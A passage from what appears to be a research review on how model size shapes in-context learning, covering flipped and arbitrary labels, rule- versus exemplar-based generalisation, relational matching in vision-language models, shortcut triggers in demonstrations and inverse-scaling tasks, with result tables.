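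A model might also work out a flipped pairing and still not apply it. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) used no demonstrations and told instruction-tuned models which word to give for which answer, so the models didn't have to work out the pairing. Larger models were generally better at using meaningless words, and the strongest did almost as well with these as with natural ones. When the words contradicted their usual meaning, performance showed no consistent trend with size. The OPT-IML models got worse as they grew, while the Flan-T5 models got worse and then better. Even the GPT-4 of March 2023 did no better than guessing when it had to swap the ordinary label names. Failing to follow flipped demonstrations therefore doesn't prove that a model missed the pattern in them.

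Training can also make up for a lack of size. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) further trained Flan-PaLM on 22 datasets in which arbitrary symbols replaced the labels. They tested it on 11 new tasks with four demonstrations per class. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 42.4.

| Flan-PaLM model | Arbitrary labels, no instruction: before | After | Ordinary labels and instruction: before | After |
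|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 63.9 | 57.6 |
| 62B | 50.5 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 75.5 |
| 540B | 58.1 | 63.6 | 82.2 | 84.4 |

With arbitrary labels, the 8-billion-parameter model did better after this training than the 62-billion-parameter model had done before it, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model likewise did better than the original 540-billion-parameter one. The training also lowered the smallest model's score on ordinary prompts by about six points. Although it included no flipped labels, it raised the rate at which all three sizes followed them by 26.5 to 34 points on average, but only to about chance, roughly where the base models already were. Larger models still did better among models with the same training, but a small model's failure to learn arbitrary labels may be due as much to its training as to its size.

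### A new category or a new name

Learning that favourable reviews are "bar" does not require a model to form a new category. It may already distinguish favourable from unfavourable reviews and only need to learn what to call them. If c(x) is the category a model already assigns to an input, and φ is the new naming scheme, its answer is

y = φ(c(x))

Two labels can be matched to two known categories in only two ways, so a single correctly labelled review is enough to choose between them. Learning a category from nothing is a much larger problem, since there are about a trillion ways to divide just 40 sentences between two labels.

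In Pan and colleagues' abstract condition, the model has to do slightly more than learn a new name for a category. The prompt doesn't mention sentiment, so the model has to identify which of the many distinctions it has learned fits the labels. That could explain why more demonstrations keep helping. But the model is still choosing among distinctions it has already learned, and the Bayesian account can accommodate this if the tasks a model has already learned include familiar categories under unfamiliar names. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models may map the patterns in the demonstrations back to concepts from training, and that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

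To test this, Wei and colleagues made the inputs unfamiliar as well, replacing words in the reviews and other texts with different words from the same prompt while keeping the labels meaningless. Small models generally fell to chance once a quarter to a half of the words had been replaced. Large models stayed above chance with more words replaced, but when every word was replaced, even the largest did no better than chance on almost every dataset. Learning arbitrary labels evidently depends on understanding the inputs. However, the test was so hard that Wei and colleagues doubted people could pass it.

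Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, used a gentler version of this test with a better control. They replaced some of the tokens in the inputs according to a fixed code, so that "school" might always become "apple". In the control prompts, they replaced the same tokens with a random choice each time. This left no code to learn, so any advantage of the fixed code must come from learning it in the prompt. On Amazon reviews with 20 demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% with the fixed code and 64.7% with random replacements. Across four models and four datasets, the fixed code helped in 13 of 16 cases, usually by less than six points. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 8-billion-parameter one in both conditions, but the gap between the conditions was no larger, so in this comparison the larger model was no better at learning the code.

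Another approach is to change the category itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, trained small transformers on artificial tasks in which a linear function of the input determined an arbitrary label. After training on enough different labels, a network could handle labels it had never seen. When a quadratic function determined the label, the network failed, and training on more labels did not help. They also gave Llama-3-8B words sorted into ten groups by a random formula applied to the model's internal representation of each word. The model did little better than the 10% expected from guessing, though it did much better when it only had to find an earlier copy of the same word and repeat its label. These results fit the idea that models can rename familiar categories but struggle to learn new ones. But the ten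 groups did not reflect anything a reader could see in the words, so the Llama result is weaker evidence about new categories of ordinary text.

Wei and colleagues had also tried a task with no familiar category. Each input was a list of N whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and its label depended on whether a weighted sum passed a hidden threshold:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N > t

With 16 numbers per input, the largest Codex model beat chance by 19 points and the smaller ones by no more than 9. All three PaLM models could do the task with up to eight numbers, and size made little difference. Scale therefore gave an advantage only among the Codex models, whose sizes are unknown, unlike those of the PaLM models, which are public. The Codex result may not show that the model learned the weights, because the published procedure appears to make them all positive. If so, lists of larger numbers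 tend to pass the threshold, and a model could beat chance using only the size of the numbers.

Kossen and colleagues' authorship test is still the best evidence that language models can learn more than a new name. Training could not have supplied the answers, and larger LLaMa-2 models did better. The models learned a new pairing, but the test does not show what they based it on, because a writing style can show in surface features such as length, punctuation or a favourite greeting.

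## The view that larger models infer rules and relations

The authorship test didn't show whether the models told two writers apart by inferring something general about each one or by matching each new message to the old ones it most resembled. Other experiments distinguish these possibilities with prompts in which a rule leads to one answer and overall similarity leads to another. Two of these experiments, one with words and one with images, give the most direct evidence that larger models abstract patterns where smaller ones don't.

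### The partial exposure test

Psychologists distinguish two ways of sorting new cases into categories. In rule-based generalisation, a learner labels a new case by the fewest features that explain the examples, while in exemplar-based generalisation it uses the case's overall similarity to the examples. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted experiments on people into a test, which they call partial exposure, for machine learning systems.

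Every item has two features. The first is A or B, and the second is X or W. The learner sees AX, AW and BW with their labels and then must label BX, a combination it has not seen. In the version below, the first feature is colour and the second is shape.

| Item | Label | Feature shared with the query |
|---|---|---|
| AX: red triangle | hib | Shape |
| AW: red square | hib | None |
| BW: blue square | fep | Colour |
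| BX: blue triangle | ? | (the query) |

Colour explains all three labels, since red things are "hib" and blue things are "fep". Shape can't explain them, because the two squares have different labels. A rule-based learner therefore labels the blue triangle "fep". An exemplar-based learner gives each label about half the time, because the blue triangle is as similar to the red triangle as to the blue square.

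The red square separates the two kinds of learner. Without it, colour and shape explain the labels equally well. Adding it rules out shape, so a rule-based learner goes by colour. But the red square shares neither colour nor shape with the blue triangle, so an exemplar-based learner has no reason to change its answer.

Adding one example turns the moderator's prompt from the first section into the same test. Both of the removed posts were threats containing "kill", and both of the kept posts were harmless and did not contain it. If the moderator adds "I know where you park and I am bringing a bat", labelled "remove", the word "kill" no longer explains every label, so a rule-based learner would keep "This heat is going to kill me". An exemplar-based learner would still find that the post about the heat shares "kill" with two of the removed posts and is harmless like the kept ones.

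Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small network to classify film reviews by sentiment, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When none of the training reviews contained "film", the network correctly classified 84% of test reviews that did. When "film" appeared in training, but only in reviews with one of the two labels, accuracy on reviews with "film" and the other label fell to 30.1%. Sentiment still explained every training label, but the word affected the network's answers. However, a learner that applies a rule everywhere will get the exceptions wrong.

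### Language models of three sizes

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the test to language models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. The prompts described coloured shapes in words and used nonsense labels such as "hib" and "fep", so the models had no prior associations between labels and shapes. Each labelled item appeared six times, in random order. The researchers averaged the results over four wordings, including "red circle" and "a circle that is red", in case word order affected the answers.

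A model might tend to go by colour whatever the examples show, and the 70-billion-parameter model did. Chan and colleagues therefore ran a control condition without AW, in which neither feature predicts the label better than the other. They measured how far adding AW moved a model's answers towards the predictive feature:

rule score = P(answer follows the predictive feature | partial exposure) − P(answer follows that feature | control)

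If a model follows colour 65% of the time in the control and 80% once the red square is in the prompt, its score is 15 percentage points. A purely exemplar-based model would score zero, however strongly it favoured colour in the control.

The 70-billion-parameter model had a positive score both when colour predicted the label and when shape did. The scores rose steadily with size, but even the largest model was only partly rule-based. Adding AW made practically no difference to the 1-billion-parameter model, which behaved almost exactly as an exemplar-based learner would.

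In the published sample prompts, the correct answer under the colour rule is the rarer label. When that answer is "fep", "hib" appears twelve times and "fep" six. A bias toward repeating the more common label would lower the rule score, so it can't explain the largest model's positive score, but it could hide a weak tendency to follow the rule in the smallest model. The test also requires less abstraction than the word "rule" may suggest, because a model only has to work out which of two familiar features matters. And three models are a small sample for establishing a trend.

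A similar pattern appears in how training data affects a model's answers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates which training texts most influenced a given output. For a model with 810 million parameters, these texts typically shared only short strings of words with the query, while for one with 52 billion, they were about the same subject. This finding concerns training data, however, not examples in a prompt.

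### Size without the right training data

Chan and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on artificial items, each made of two strings of numbers. The networks generalised entirely by rule from labels they had learned during training, but when the labelled items were in the prompt, they generalised by similarity and split their answers between the two labels. Adding attention heads (which move information between positions in the text) or layers did not make them more rule-based.

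The researchers offer two explanations for why their networks differed from the language models. The networks may have been too small, or size may help only with the right kind of training data. The second explanation has some support, since a transformer trained on prompts that required a rule became completely rule-based. Chan and colleagues think ordinary language contains many rule-based patterns, and that only larger models pick them up. Size doesn't make every network more rule-based. Dasgupta and colleagues found that widening a simple network made it more exemplar-based, and that size made no difference among networks trained to classify photographs of faces.

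More recent work suggests that the training data also matters. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers on sequences of arbitrary symbols that followed one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. To check whether a network represented the pattern itself, they replaced the part of its internal activity that stood for one pattern with the part that stood for the other, and counted how often its answer changed to match. They did this as soon as each network reached 95% accuracy. With 50 different symbols in the training data, the answer never changed. With 100, it changed 5% of the time, and with 500 or more, it nearly always changed.

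In another experiment, each symbol always played the same role in training, so a network could learn the roles of individual symbols and ignore the pattern. Accuracy on similar sequences was nearly perfect, but the intervention almost never changed the answer. The networks with few symbols did learn to represent the pattern if training continued long enough. All these transformers were nearly the same size, so the differences in their results came from the variety of the data and the length of training. Li and Webb did not test whether a larger network would need less varied data or less training.

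### Can an exemplar model pass for an abstract one?

A learner that only stores examples may look as though it has learned an abstraction. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, demonstrated this for one kind of evidence. Jian and Manning had reported that, early in training, the language model GPT-2 distinguished verbs like "give" and "sell" from verbs like "go" and "walk" before it distinguished verbs within each class. They took this as a sign that it learns abstract classes first. Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated learners that keep a separate count for every verb and share nothing between verbs. After n observations of verb v, such a learner estimates the probability that word t follows it as

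P(t | v) = (count of t after v + k) / (n + kV)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and k controls how little each observation changes the estimate. When k was 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of runs. When k was 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70%, although the learner had no representation of classes. The order in which the differences appear therefore can't show that a model learns abstractions first.

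This does not directly undermine the partial exposure test, which measures how a model labels an unseen combination rather than what it learns first. A learner that kept separate counts for every combination would have none for BX, so adding AW could not change its answer and it would score zero. A learner that compared BX with the examples, weighting both features equally, would also score zero, because AW shares no feature with BX. Neither would produce the 70-billion-parameter model's positive score.

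But other exemplar-based learners might look rule-based on this test. Dasgupta and colleagues checked it on statistical models whose workings they knew. A Gaussian process, which predicts from similarity to stored examples, generally came out as exemplar-based, but it looked more rule-based when they adjusted it to treat more distant examples as similar. A learner could also compare every query with the examples but give colour extra weight after seeing that colour predicts the labels. The 70-billion-parameter model's score shows that it used the red square to work out which feature mattered, but it could have done so without representing a rule. Houghton and Kapatsinski question whether abstract and item-specific knowledge are separable at all in a neural network. Dasgupta and colleagues treat rule-based and exemplar-based generalisation as ends of a continuum, and on that view the result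 is still a shift towards the rule-based end.

A stricter test would be one where relying on similar examples gives the wrong answer. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes such a test, in which a network predicts whether a cell in a row will be on or off. The correct answer depends on whether an odd or even number of cells in its neighbourhood are on, so changing any one cell reverses it. The most similar neighbourhoods therefore all have the opposite answer. The researchers withheld one neighbourhood's answer from a two-layer transformer, which still predicted it with up to 100% accuracy. This shows that transformers can do more than interpolate between similar examples, but the network learned the rule by changing its weights, not from a prompt.

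### Matching objects or relations

Unlike colour or shape, a relation such as "the outer two are the same size" holds between items and can recur among objects that look nothing like the originals. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which take both images and text, generalise by relations. They used relational match-to-sample, a task from research on children and apes. Young children tend to match the objects and gradually shift towards matching the relation as they grow up.

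A model sees two sample images and reads that both show an "XXX", or another nonsense label. It then chooses which of two further images is also an "XXX". In one trial, both samples show a small object, then a large one, then another small one. One option, the relational match, repeats that size pattern with new objects, while the other, the object match, reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern.

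In the main experiment, each image has three objects, and the relation consists of a colour pattern and a size pattern. Each pattern can be AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB or ABC, where the same letter means the same colour or size. With three colours and three sizes, there are 27 ways to colour the objects and 27 ways to size them, which gives 729 trials. Every model did each trial twice, with the two choices in opposite orders, so each model made 1,458 judgements. A model that always answered "A" would therefore choose the relational match 50% of the time.

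The table shows how often each model chose the relational match, in per cent. Models were instructed to answer without any reasoning in the direct-answer condition and to think step by step before answering in the chain-of-thought condition.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 E2B | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 74.3 | 97.9 |
| Gemma-4 26B | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 |
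| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.3 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| InternVL3 1B | 50.1 | 48.5 |
| InternVL3 2B | 49.5 | 46.1 |
| InternVL3 8B | 28.9 | 51.7 |
| InternVL3 14B | 54.1 | 90.6 |
| InternVL3 38B | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5 | 99.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2 | 83.4 |
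| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Larger models in each open family generally chose the relation more often. Gemma-4's rate rose from 26.3% to 100%. Qwen3.5's rose from 50.0% to 89.3% at 9 billion parameters, then fell to 85.9% at 27 billion, which Minegishi and colleagues attribute to noise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by 57.5 percentage points, but the researchers describe this as a difference in capability because they can't compare the models' sizes.

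Small models do not always match surface features. The two smallest InternVL3 models scored 50%, with no consistent preference for either image, so they evidently did not yet show the ability to match surface features on this task. The 8-billion-parameter model fell to 28.9%, choosing the familiar objects about 71% of the time. Only the 38-billion-parameter model reliably chose the image that matched the relation. Qwen3.5 0.8B also scored 50%, because it tended to answer "A" regardless of the images.

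Reasoning before answering made a larger difference than size in some cases. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 42.5% to 99.9% and Gemma-4 E2B's from 26.3% to 83.6%. In the written reasoning that Minegishi and colleagues inspected, the models identified the pattern shared by the samples and then looked for it in the two choices. But reasoning did little or nothing for the smallest Qwen3.5 and InternVL3 models, and slightly lowered the rates of Qwen3.5 4B and 9B. A model may need a certain level of ability before reasoning helps it on this task.

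The models' choices also depended on the images. Showing more objects made the pattern more obvious, and InternVL3 14B went from choosing the relation 10% of the time with two objects to 83% with twenty. Small random changes to the objects' colours and sizes made models choose the relation less often, especially smaller models. Under the strongest changes, Gemma-4 26B fell from about 100% to 92%, and E4B from about 75% to 50%. The researchers meant these changes to keep every object in the same colour and size category, but at the higher settings a green object could look lime or yellow. Some of the decline may therefore come from models misreading colours rather than failing to grasp the relation.

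### Two competing circuits

Minegishi and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of these choices. At each layer, they measured how similar the model's representations of the four images were, and compared the results with two ideal patterns, one in which the relational match resembled the samples and one in which the object match did. In Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, the early layers fitted the object pattern and the later layers fitted the relational one, so these larger models still registered surface features before the relation came to dominate. The change came about 45% of the way through the 4B model and 30% of the way through the 9B model.

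Qwen3.5 0.8B fitted the object pattern at every layer but showed no preference for the object match, choosing each image half the time, so the internal pattern did not determine its choice. The measurements show what information a layer organises, which is not always what the model uses.

To test which attention heads caused the model's choices, the researchers copied the output of one head at a time from a trial with the two choices in the opposite order. The two heads that stood out in Gemma-4 26B were one in layer 12 of 30, which supported the object match, and one in layer 28, which supported the relational match. Disabling the three strongest relational heads reduced the share of relational matches in the model's direct answers from 100% to 50%. With chain of thought, the share was 100% even with those heads disabled, so the model could find the relation through written reasoning without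 them.

The fall to 50% doesn't quite fit the idea of two rival circuits, because the rate should have dropped well below 50% if the object circuit had taken over. The model seems instead to have lost its ability to choose between the images, though the test used only 60 judgements per condition. The heads do seem to have a wider role, since disabling them also lowered performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured grid puzzles, more than disabling three random heads did.

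### Preferences, ceilings and images

Relational match-to-sample measures which of two readings of a label a model prefers. Both test images have something in common with the samples, and Minegishi and colleagues do not treat either choice as an error. A low rate of relational choices therefore doesn't show that a model can't detect the relation. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the relation less than half the time when answering directly and almost always after reasoning, so it could detect the relation. Puzzles with a single intended answer, such as those in ConceptARC, measure accuracy better. Preference still matters when a user asks for labels without reasoning, because the model's default reading then determines the answer.

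The main task is also too easy for the strongest models. A score of 100% can't show whether a model could handle harder relations, or whether it used a simpler strategy, such as picking the image whose objects all had the same shape, as the samples' objects did. Removing that cue changed how often models chose the relation by less than two percentage points, but the researchers checked this only in six models that already chose it at least 89% of the time.

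They also tried another relation, in which the two samples shared only the number of objects. GPT-5.4 fell to 82.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 to 93.0%. Larger open models again did better than smaller ones, with InternVL3 rising from 25.8% at 8 billion parameters to 98.4% at 38 billion. However, Gemma-4 26B reached only 57.0%, which is not clearly different from chance with 128 judgements. It had been nearly perfect on patterns of colour and size, so its preference for relations evidently depended on the relation.

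Results from images may not carry over to text. A small model might choose the wrong image because it recognizes the objects less accurately, which is consistent with its greater sensitivity to noise. The effect of size can also vary between visual tasks. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, compared 19 vision-language models from four families and found 13 types of question on which larger models did worse than smaller ones in more than one family.

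Some text-only experiments show models inferring relations. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made of randomly chosen words or word pieces, followed by an incomplete third. It completed 95% of them correctly. The examples shared no words with the third sequence, so matching words could not produce the answer. The model relied partly on attention heads that largely coincide with those that produce "function vectors", internal signals of which task to do. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested more complicated rules, such as "blue or small, but not both", with objects described in words. They found that language models matched the way people learn such rules at least as well as the best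 earlier models, which build rules from a fixed set of logical concepts.

Neither of these results establishes that size makes the difference. The closest text-based comparison is *ICLEval* (2024), which tested models from about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on learning rules from examples and on copying text exactly from the prompt. Larger models were usually better at learning rules but had no clear advantage at copying. Llama 3 70B had the highest score on every rule-learning task. The scores are roughly what one would expect if size helps with abstraction more than with surface matching, but models of similar size also differed considerably. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B learned in context about as well as some models five to ten times as large.

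## The view that larger models also pick up more misleading cues

One extra example moved Chan and colleagues' largest model towards the rule but barely affected their smallest. A model that responds more to its examples may also respond more to their flaws, such as a wrong label, an irrelevant sentence or a word that happens to go with one label. On this view, larger models use more of everything in the prompt, including these flaws, so they still match surface features even as they start to abstract patterns.

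Song, Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* and concluded that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. They suggest the cause is the task learning that Pan and colleagues found in large models. Song and colleagues distinguish between shortcuts a model acquires from the demonstrations and preferences it has regardless of them, such as a preference for common words as labels. Only the acquired shortcuts show what a model takes from its examples.

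### Planting a trigger in the demonstrations

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested for acquired shortcuts by adding a trigger, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every demonstration with one label. They then added it to test items with the other label. For example, the favourable reviews in a prompt might end with the trigger, and so might the unfavourable review that the model has to label. The model answers "negative" if it goes by sentiment and "positive" if it goes by the trigger. The drop in accuracy compared with ordinary prompts and test items measures how much the model relied on the trigger.

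The trigger might also have changed the meaning of the reviews, so Tang and colleagues added it to only the demonstrations or only the test items. Neither changed accuracy by more than about six points.

Tang and colleagues tested two GPT-2 models and four OPT models with four demonstrations per prompt. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and MR) and one of product reviews (CR). The word trigger was a common word, which they give as "water" in one place and "movie" in another.

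| Model | Word, SST-2 | Word, MR | Word, CR | Sentence, SST-2 | Sentence, MR | Sentence, CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-base | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT2-large | 51.1 | 41.5 | 8.6 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 5.8 | 16.2 | 7.8 | 21.8 | 17.5 | 49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.8 | 13.7 | 3.8 | 27.4 | 17.4 | 58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.5 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 23.6 | 20.1 | 49.2 |
| OPT-13B | 20.6 | 15.6 | 24.4 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 34.6 |

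Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts. The GPT-2 figures are weak support for this, because GPT2-base scored only 50% to 52% on ordinary reviews. It was guessing, so it had no ability to judge sentiment that a trigger could disrupt. Triggers still affected it. With the sentence trigger, its accuracy on product reviews fell to 9.9%, about as low as GPT2-large's 10.4%.

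The OPT models allow a better comparison because they could all do the task, with average accuracies of 85% to 93%. With the word trigger, the largest model's accuracy fell much more than the others'. The average drops, from smallest model to largest, were 9.9, 6.1, 8.8 and 20.2 points. The sentence trigger shows no clear trend, with average drops of 29.7, 34.4, 31.0 and 33.2 points. On product reviews, the 13-billion-parameter model lost the least of the four. It also had the highest average accuracy with the sentence trigger, at 60.2%, though the 6.7-billion-parameter model was only a point behind.

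Tang and colleagues report the same trend in information extraction, but their OPT figures show the opposite. In one of these tasks, a model had to copy a film director's name out of a sentence. The trigger surrounded the director's name in the demonstrations and an actor's name in the test items. Across two datasets and two triggers, the largest OPT model always lost less accuracy than the smallest. In one case, the largest lost 6.6 points and the smallest lost 15.6.

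In a further experiment using prompts with eight demonstrations, a trigger in just one of them lowered accuracy more than a trigger in all four that had the target label. When only one favourable review contains the trigger, the trigger cannot explain why the other three are "positive". Sentiment explains all eight labels, so a rule-based learner would use it. The models behaved more as if they had found the one demonstration that shared an odd sentence with the query and copied its label. Tang and colleagues see this as a "remarkable ability" to identify shortcuts, but it also looks like ordinary surface matching.

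### Why covering more features can let in more noise

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* They analysed two kinds of small network, each trained on prompts full of examples.

The first is a one-layer transformer that does linear regression. Each input is a list of d independent features, and its label y is their weighted sum, w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The weights change from task to task, so the network has to work them out from the prompt. Shi and colleagues order the features by variance, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. High-variance features stand for useful signals, such as the words "positive" and "negative", and low-variance ones for less useful words such as "even" and "just". The size of the network is r, the number of features it can use when it compares the query with the examples. (Technically, r is the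 rank of a weight matrix.)

They proved that the best network of size r keeps the r features with the highest variance and ignores the others. For M demonstrations and a query x_q, its prediction is

ŷ = Σ_{j ≤ r} v_j · [ (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢⱼ ] · x_qj

The part in square brackets measures how closely feature j goes with the label in the demonstrations. The factor v_j adjusts for the feature's variance. If N is the number of examples in each training prompt, then

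v_j = N / [ (N + 1)λ_j + λ₁ + … + λ_d ] for j ≤ r, and v_j = 0 for j > r

A feature beyond the first r therefore cannot affect the answer, however well it matches the labels in the prompt. A small network is thus not misled by accidental patterns in those features, but it also cannot learn real ones from them.

The expected error shows both effects. Let S be the part of the label's variance that comes from the first r features, R the part that comes from the features the network ignores, and σ² the variance of random errors in the demonstrations' labels. If the training prompts were long, the expected squared error is approximately

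R + [ (r + 1)S + r(R + σ²) ] / M

Increasing r lowers R, the signal the network misses, but also multiplies the noise in the second term. The next table applies this formula to a network with two features and one with ten, with S and R adding to 1. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

| Features that determine the label | Label noise σ² | Demonstrations | Error, r = 2 | Error, r = 10 |
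|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 0 | 16 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| First two | 1 | 16 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| First two | 1 | 160 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Half the signal in the first two, half in the next eight | 1 | 160 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The larger network does worse in the first row even though every label is correct. With only 16 examples, some irrelevant features correlate with the label by chance, and the larger network uses them. With noisy labels, it does worse than always answering zero would. But when the task depends partly on the less prominent features and there are plenty of examples, the larger network is much better. On this account, larger models learn more from a prompt and are easier to mislead because they also use less prominent features.

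The second network has two layers and classifies inputs by parity. Each input has d features with values of +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them, which is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. The relevant pair changes from task to task, but in most training tasks it comes from a small set of k important features. Here, size means the number of attention heads. Most heads each divide the features into two groups according to one binary digit of their position in the list. The positions of any two features differ in at least one digit, so log₂ k such divisions are enough to tell k features apart.

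With eight features, two of them important, the smaller network has 2(log₂ 2 + 1) = 4 heads and covers only the important pair. The larger has 2(log₂ 8 + 1) = 8 heads, including copies of the smaller network's four, and covers every pair. When a task uses only the important features, both networks pick up the signal. The noise that reaches the smaller network, as a fraction of the noise that reaches the larger one, is on average

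(log₂ k + 1) / (log₂ d + 1)

or one half in this example. Shi and colleagues add that the difference in robustness appears only when there is noise both in training and in the prompt. If a larger network had learned no irrelevant patterns in training, it would be as robust as a smaller one.

The theory leaves out semantic priors, because these networks process numbers and their labels have no ordinary meaning to override. At any size, reversing every label in the prompt reverses the regression formula's prediction but leaves the parity network's answer unchanged, because that network's heads come in mirrored pairs. Neither network can therefore explain why larger language models follow a complete flip more than small ones do. The theory applies better to prompts with a few wrong labels, which act as noise. It also describes the best possible network of each size, which training may not produce,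 and it treats size as a single quantity, while real models grow in depth, width and training data together.

Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters on five classification tasks. As in Wei and colleagues' results, larger models lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose. In another test, they attached an irrelevant sentence from a mathematics problem to each film review and measured how strongly the final layer's attention connected the label to each part. The label was connected mainly to the review in Llama 2 13B, and to both parts in the 70-billion-parameter version. This fits the theory, but the test compared only two models, and attention to a sentence does not show that the sentence changed the answer.

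### Preferences that resist a shortcut

A large model does not pick up every cue that fits the labels. In one test by Si and colleagues, the favourable reviews in the prompt ended with an exclamation mark and the unfavourable ones with a full stop. When sentiment and punctuation conflicted in the test items, davinci, the base version of GPT-3, followed sentiment 98.3% of the time, and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 did so 99.1% of the time.

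Tang and colleagues' sentence trigger, by contrast, cut OPT-13B's accuracy on film reviews by about a third. Model size is only one possible reason for the difference. An added sentence is more conspicuous than a punctuation mark, and Si and colleagues used 16 demonstrations instead of four. Tang and colleagues found that triggers generally did less damage with more demonstrations. Si and colleagues did not test smaller versions of GPT-3 because these often did no better than guessing on some of the tasks.

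They compared the clearer examples described earlier with three other ways of changing the models' preferences: label words that named the intended feature, an instruction, and a stock explanation after each demonstration, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark." The table shows the percentage of the models' answers that matched the intended feature when it conflicted with sentiment.

| Intended feature | Model | No change | Clearer examples | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
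|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation | davinci | 1.7 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 31.4 |
| Final punctuation | text-davinci-002 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 |
| Length | davinci | 1.6 | 64.8 | 69.3 | 2.2 | 37.9 |
| Length | text-davinci-002 | 1.4 | 23.9 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 |
| Film or restaurant review | davinci | 43.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 22.4 | 74.2 |
| Film or restaurant review | text-davinci-002 | 7.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 |

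Both models switched easily from sentiment to the subject of the review, but not to punctuation. Even with the clearer examples, where all 16 demonstrations fitted punctuation and eight contradicted sentiment, text-davinci-002 went by punctuation only 2% of the time. Its preference for other features protects it from accidental patterns in punctuation, but also stops it from learning a punctuation rule when the user wants one.

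For online comments, text-davinci-002 had no strong preference to overcome, and all four methods raised the share of its answers that followed toxicity from 45.9% to between 52.8% and 60.6%.

### Misleading examples at larger sizes

The effect of a misleading cue can also reverse as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One of the 11 winning tasks, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He wins, but the right answer is still "no", because he could expect to lose money.

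The prompt contains ten correctly labelled examples. In all of them, people who took good bets won and people who took bad ones lost, so the outcome predicts the label as well as the expected value does. In the test questions, the outcome and the expected value conflict. Small models answered roughly at random, and accuracy in most model families fell below chance as training compute increased, although GPT-4 did well.

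Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same test to four PaLM models. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent. The first row is for the original prompt, the second is for the prompt with one fixed example of the whole task added, and the third is for the prompt with written reasoning added to that example.

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
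| Original | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| One added example | 54.0 | 14.0 | 61.3 | 86.7 |
| Added example with reasoning | 54.9 | 56.5 | 90.8 | 97.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter model followed the outcome about 80% of the time with the original prompt, while the largest model usually went by the expected value. Wei, Kim and colleagues speculate that the smallest model could use neither feature, medium-sized models could use only the easier one, and the largest could ignore that feature and do the real task. The 1-billion-parameter model was also trained on far less text than the others, so the initial fall may not be due to size alone. But the recovery from 8 to 540 billion parameters was among models trained on the same amount of text. Tang and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters, so their results could not have shown a recovery at larger sizes.

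Another task from the contest, Repetitive Algebra, gave less consistent results. All but the last of the ten example problems had the same answer as the test question. Larger GPT-3 models did worse than smaller ones, apparently because they copied the last example's answer, but PaLM's accuracy rose steadily with size, from 22.0% to 90.6%.

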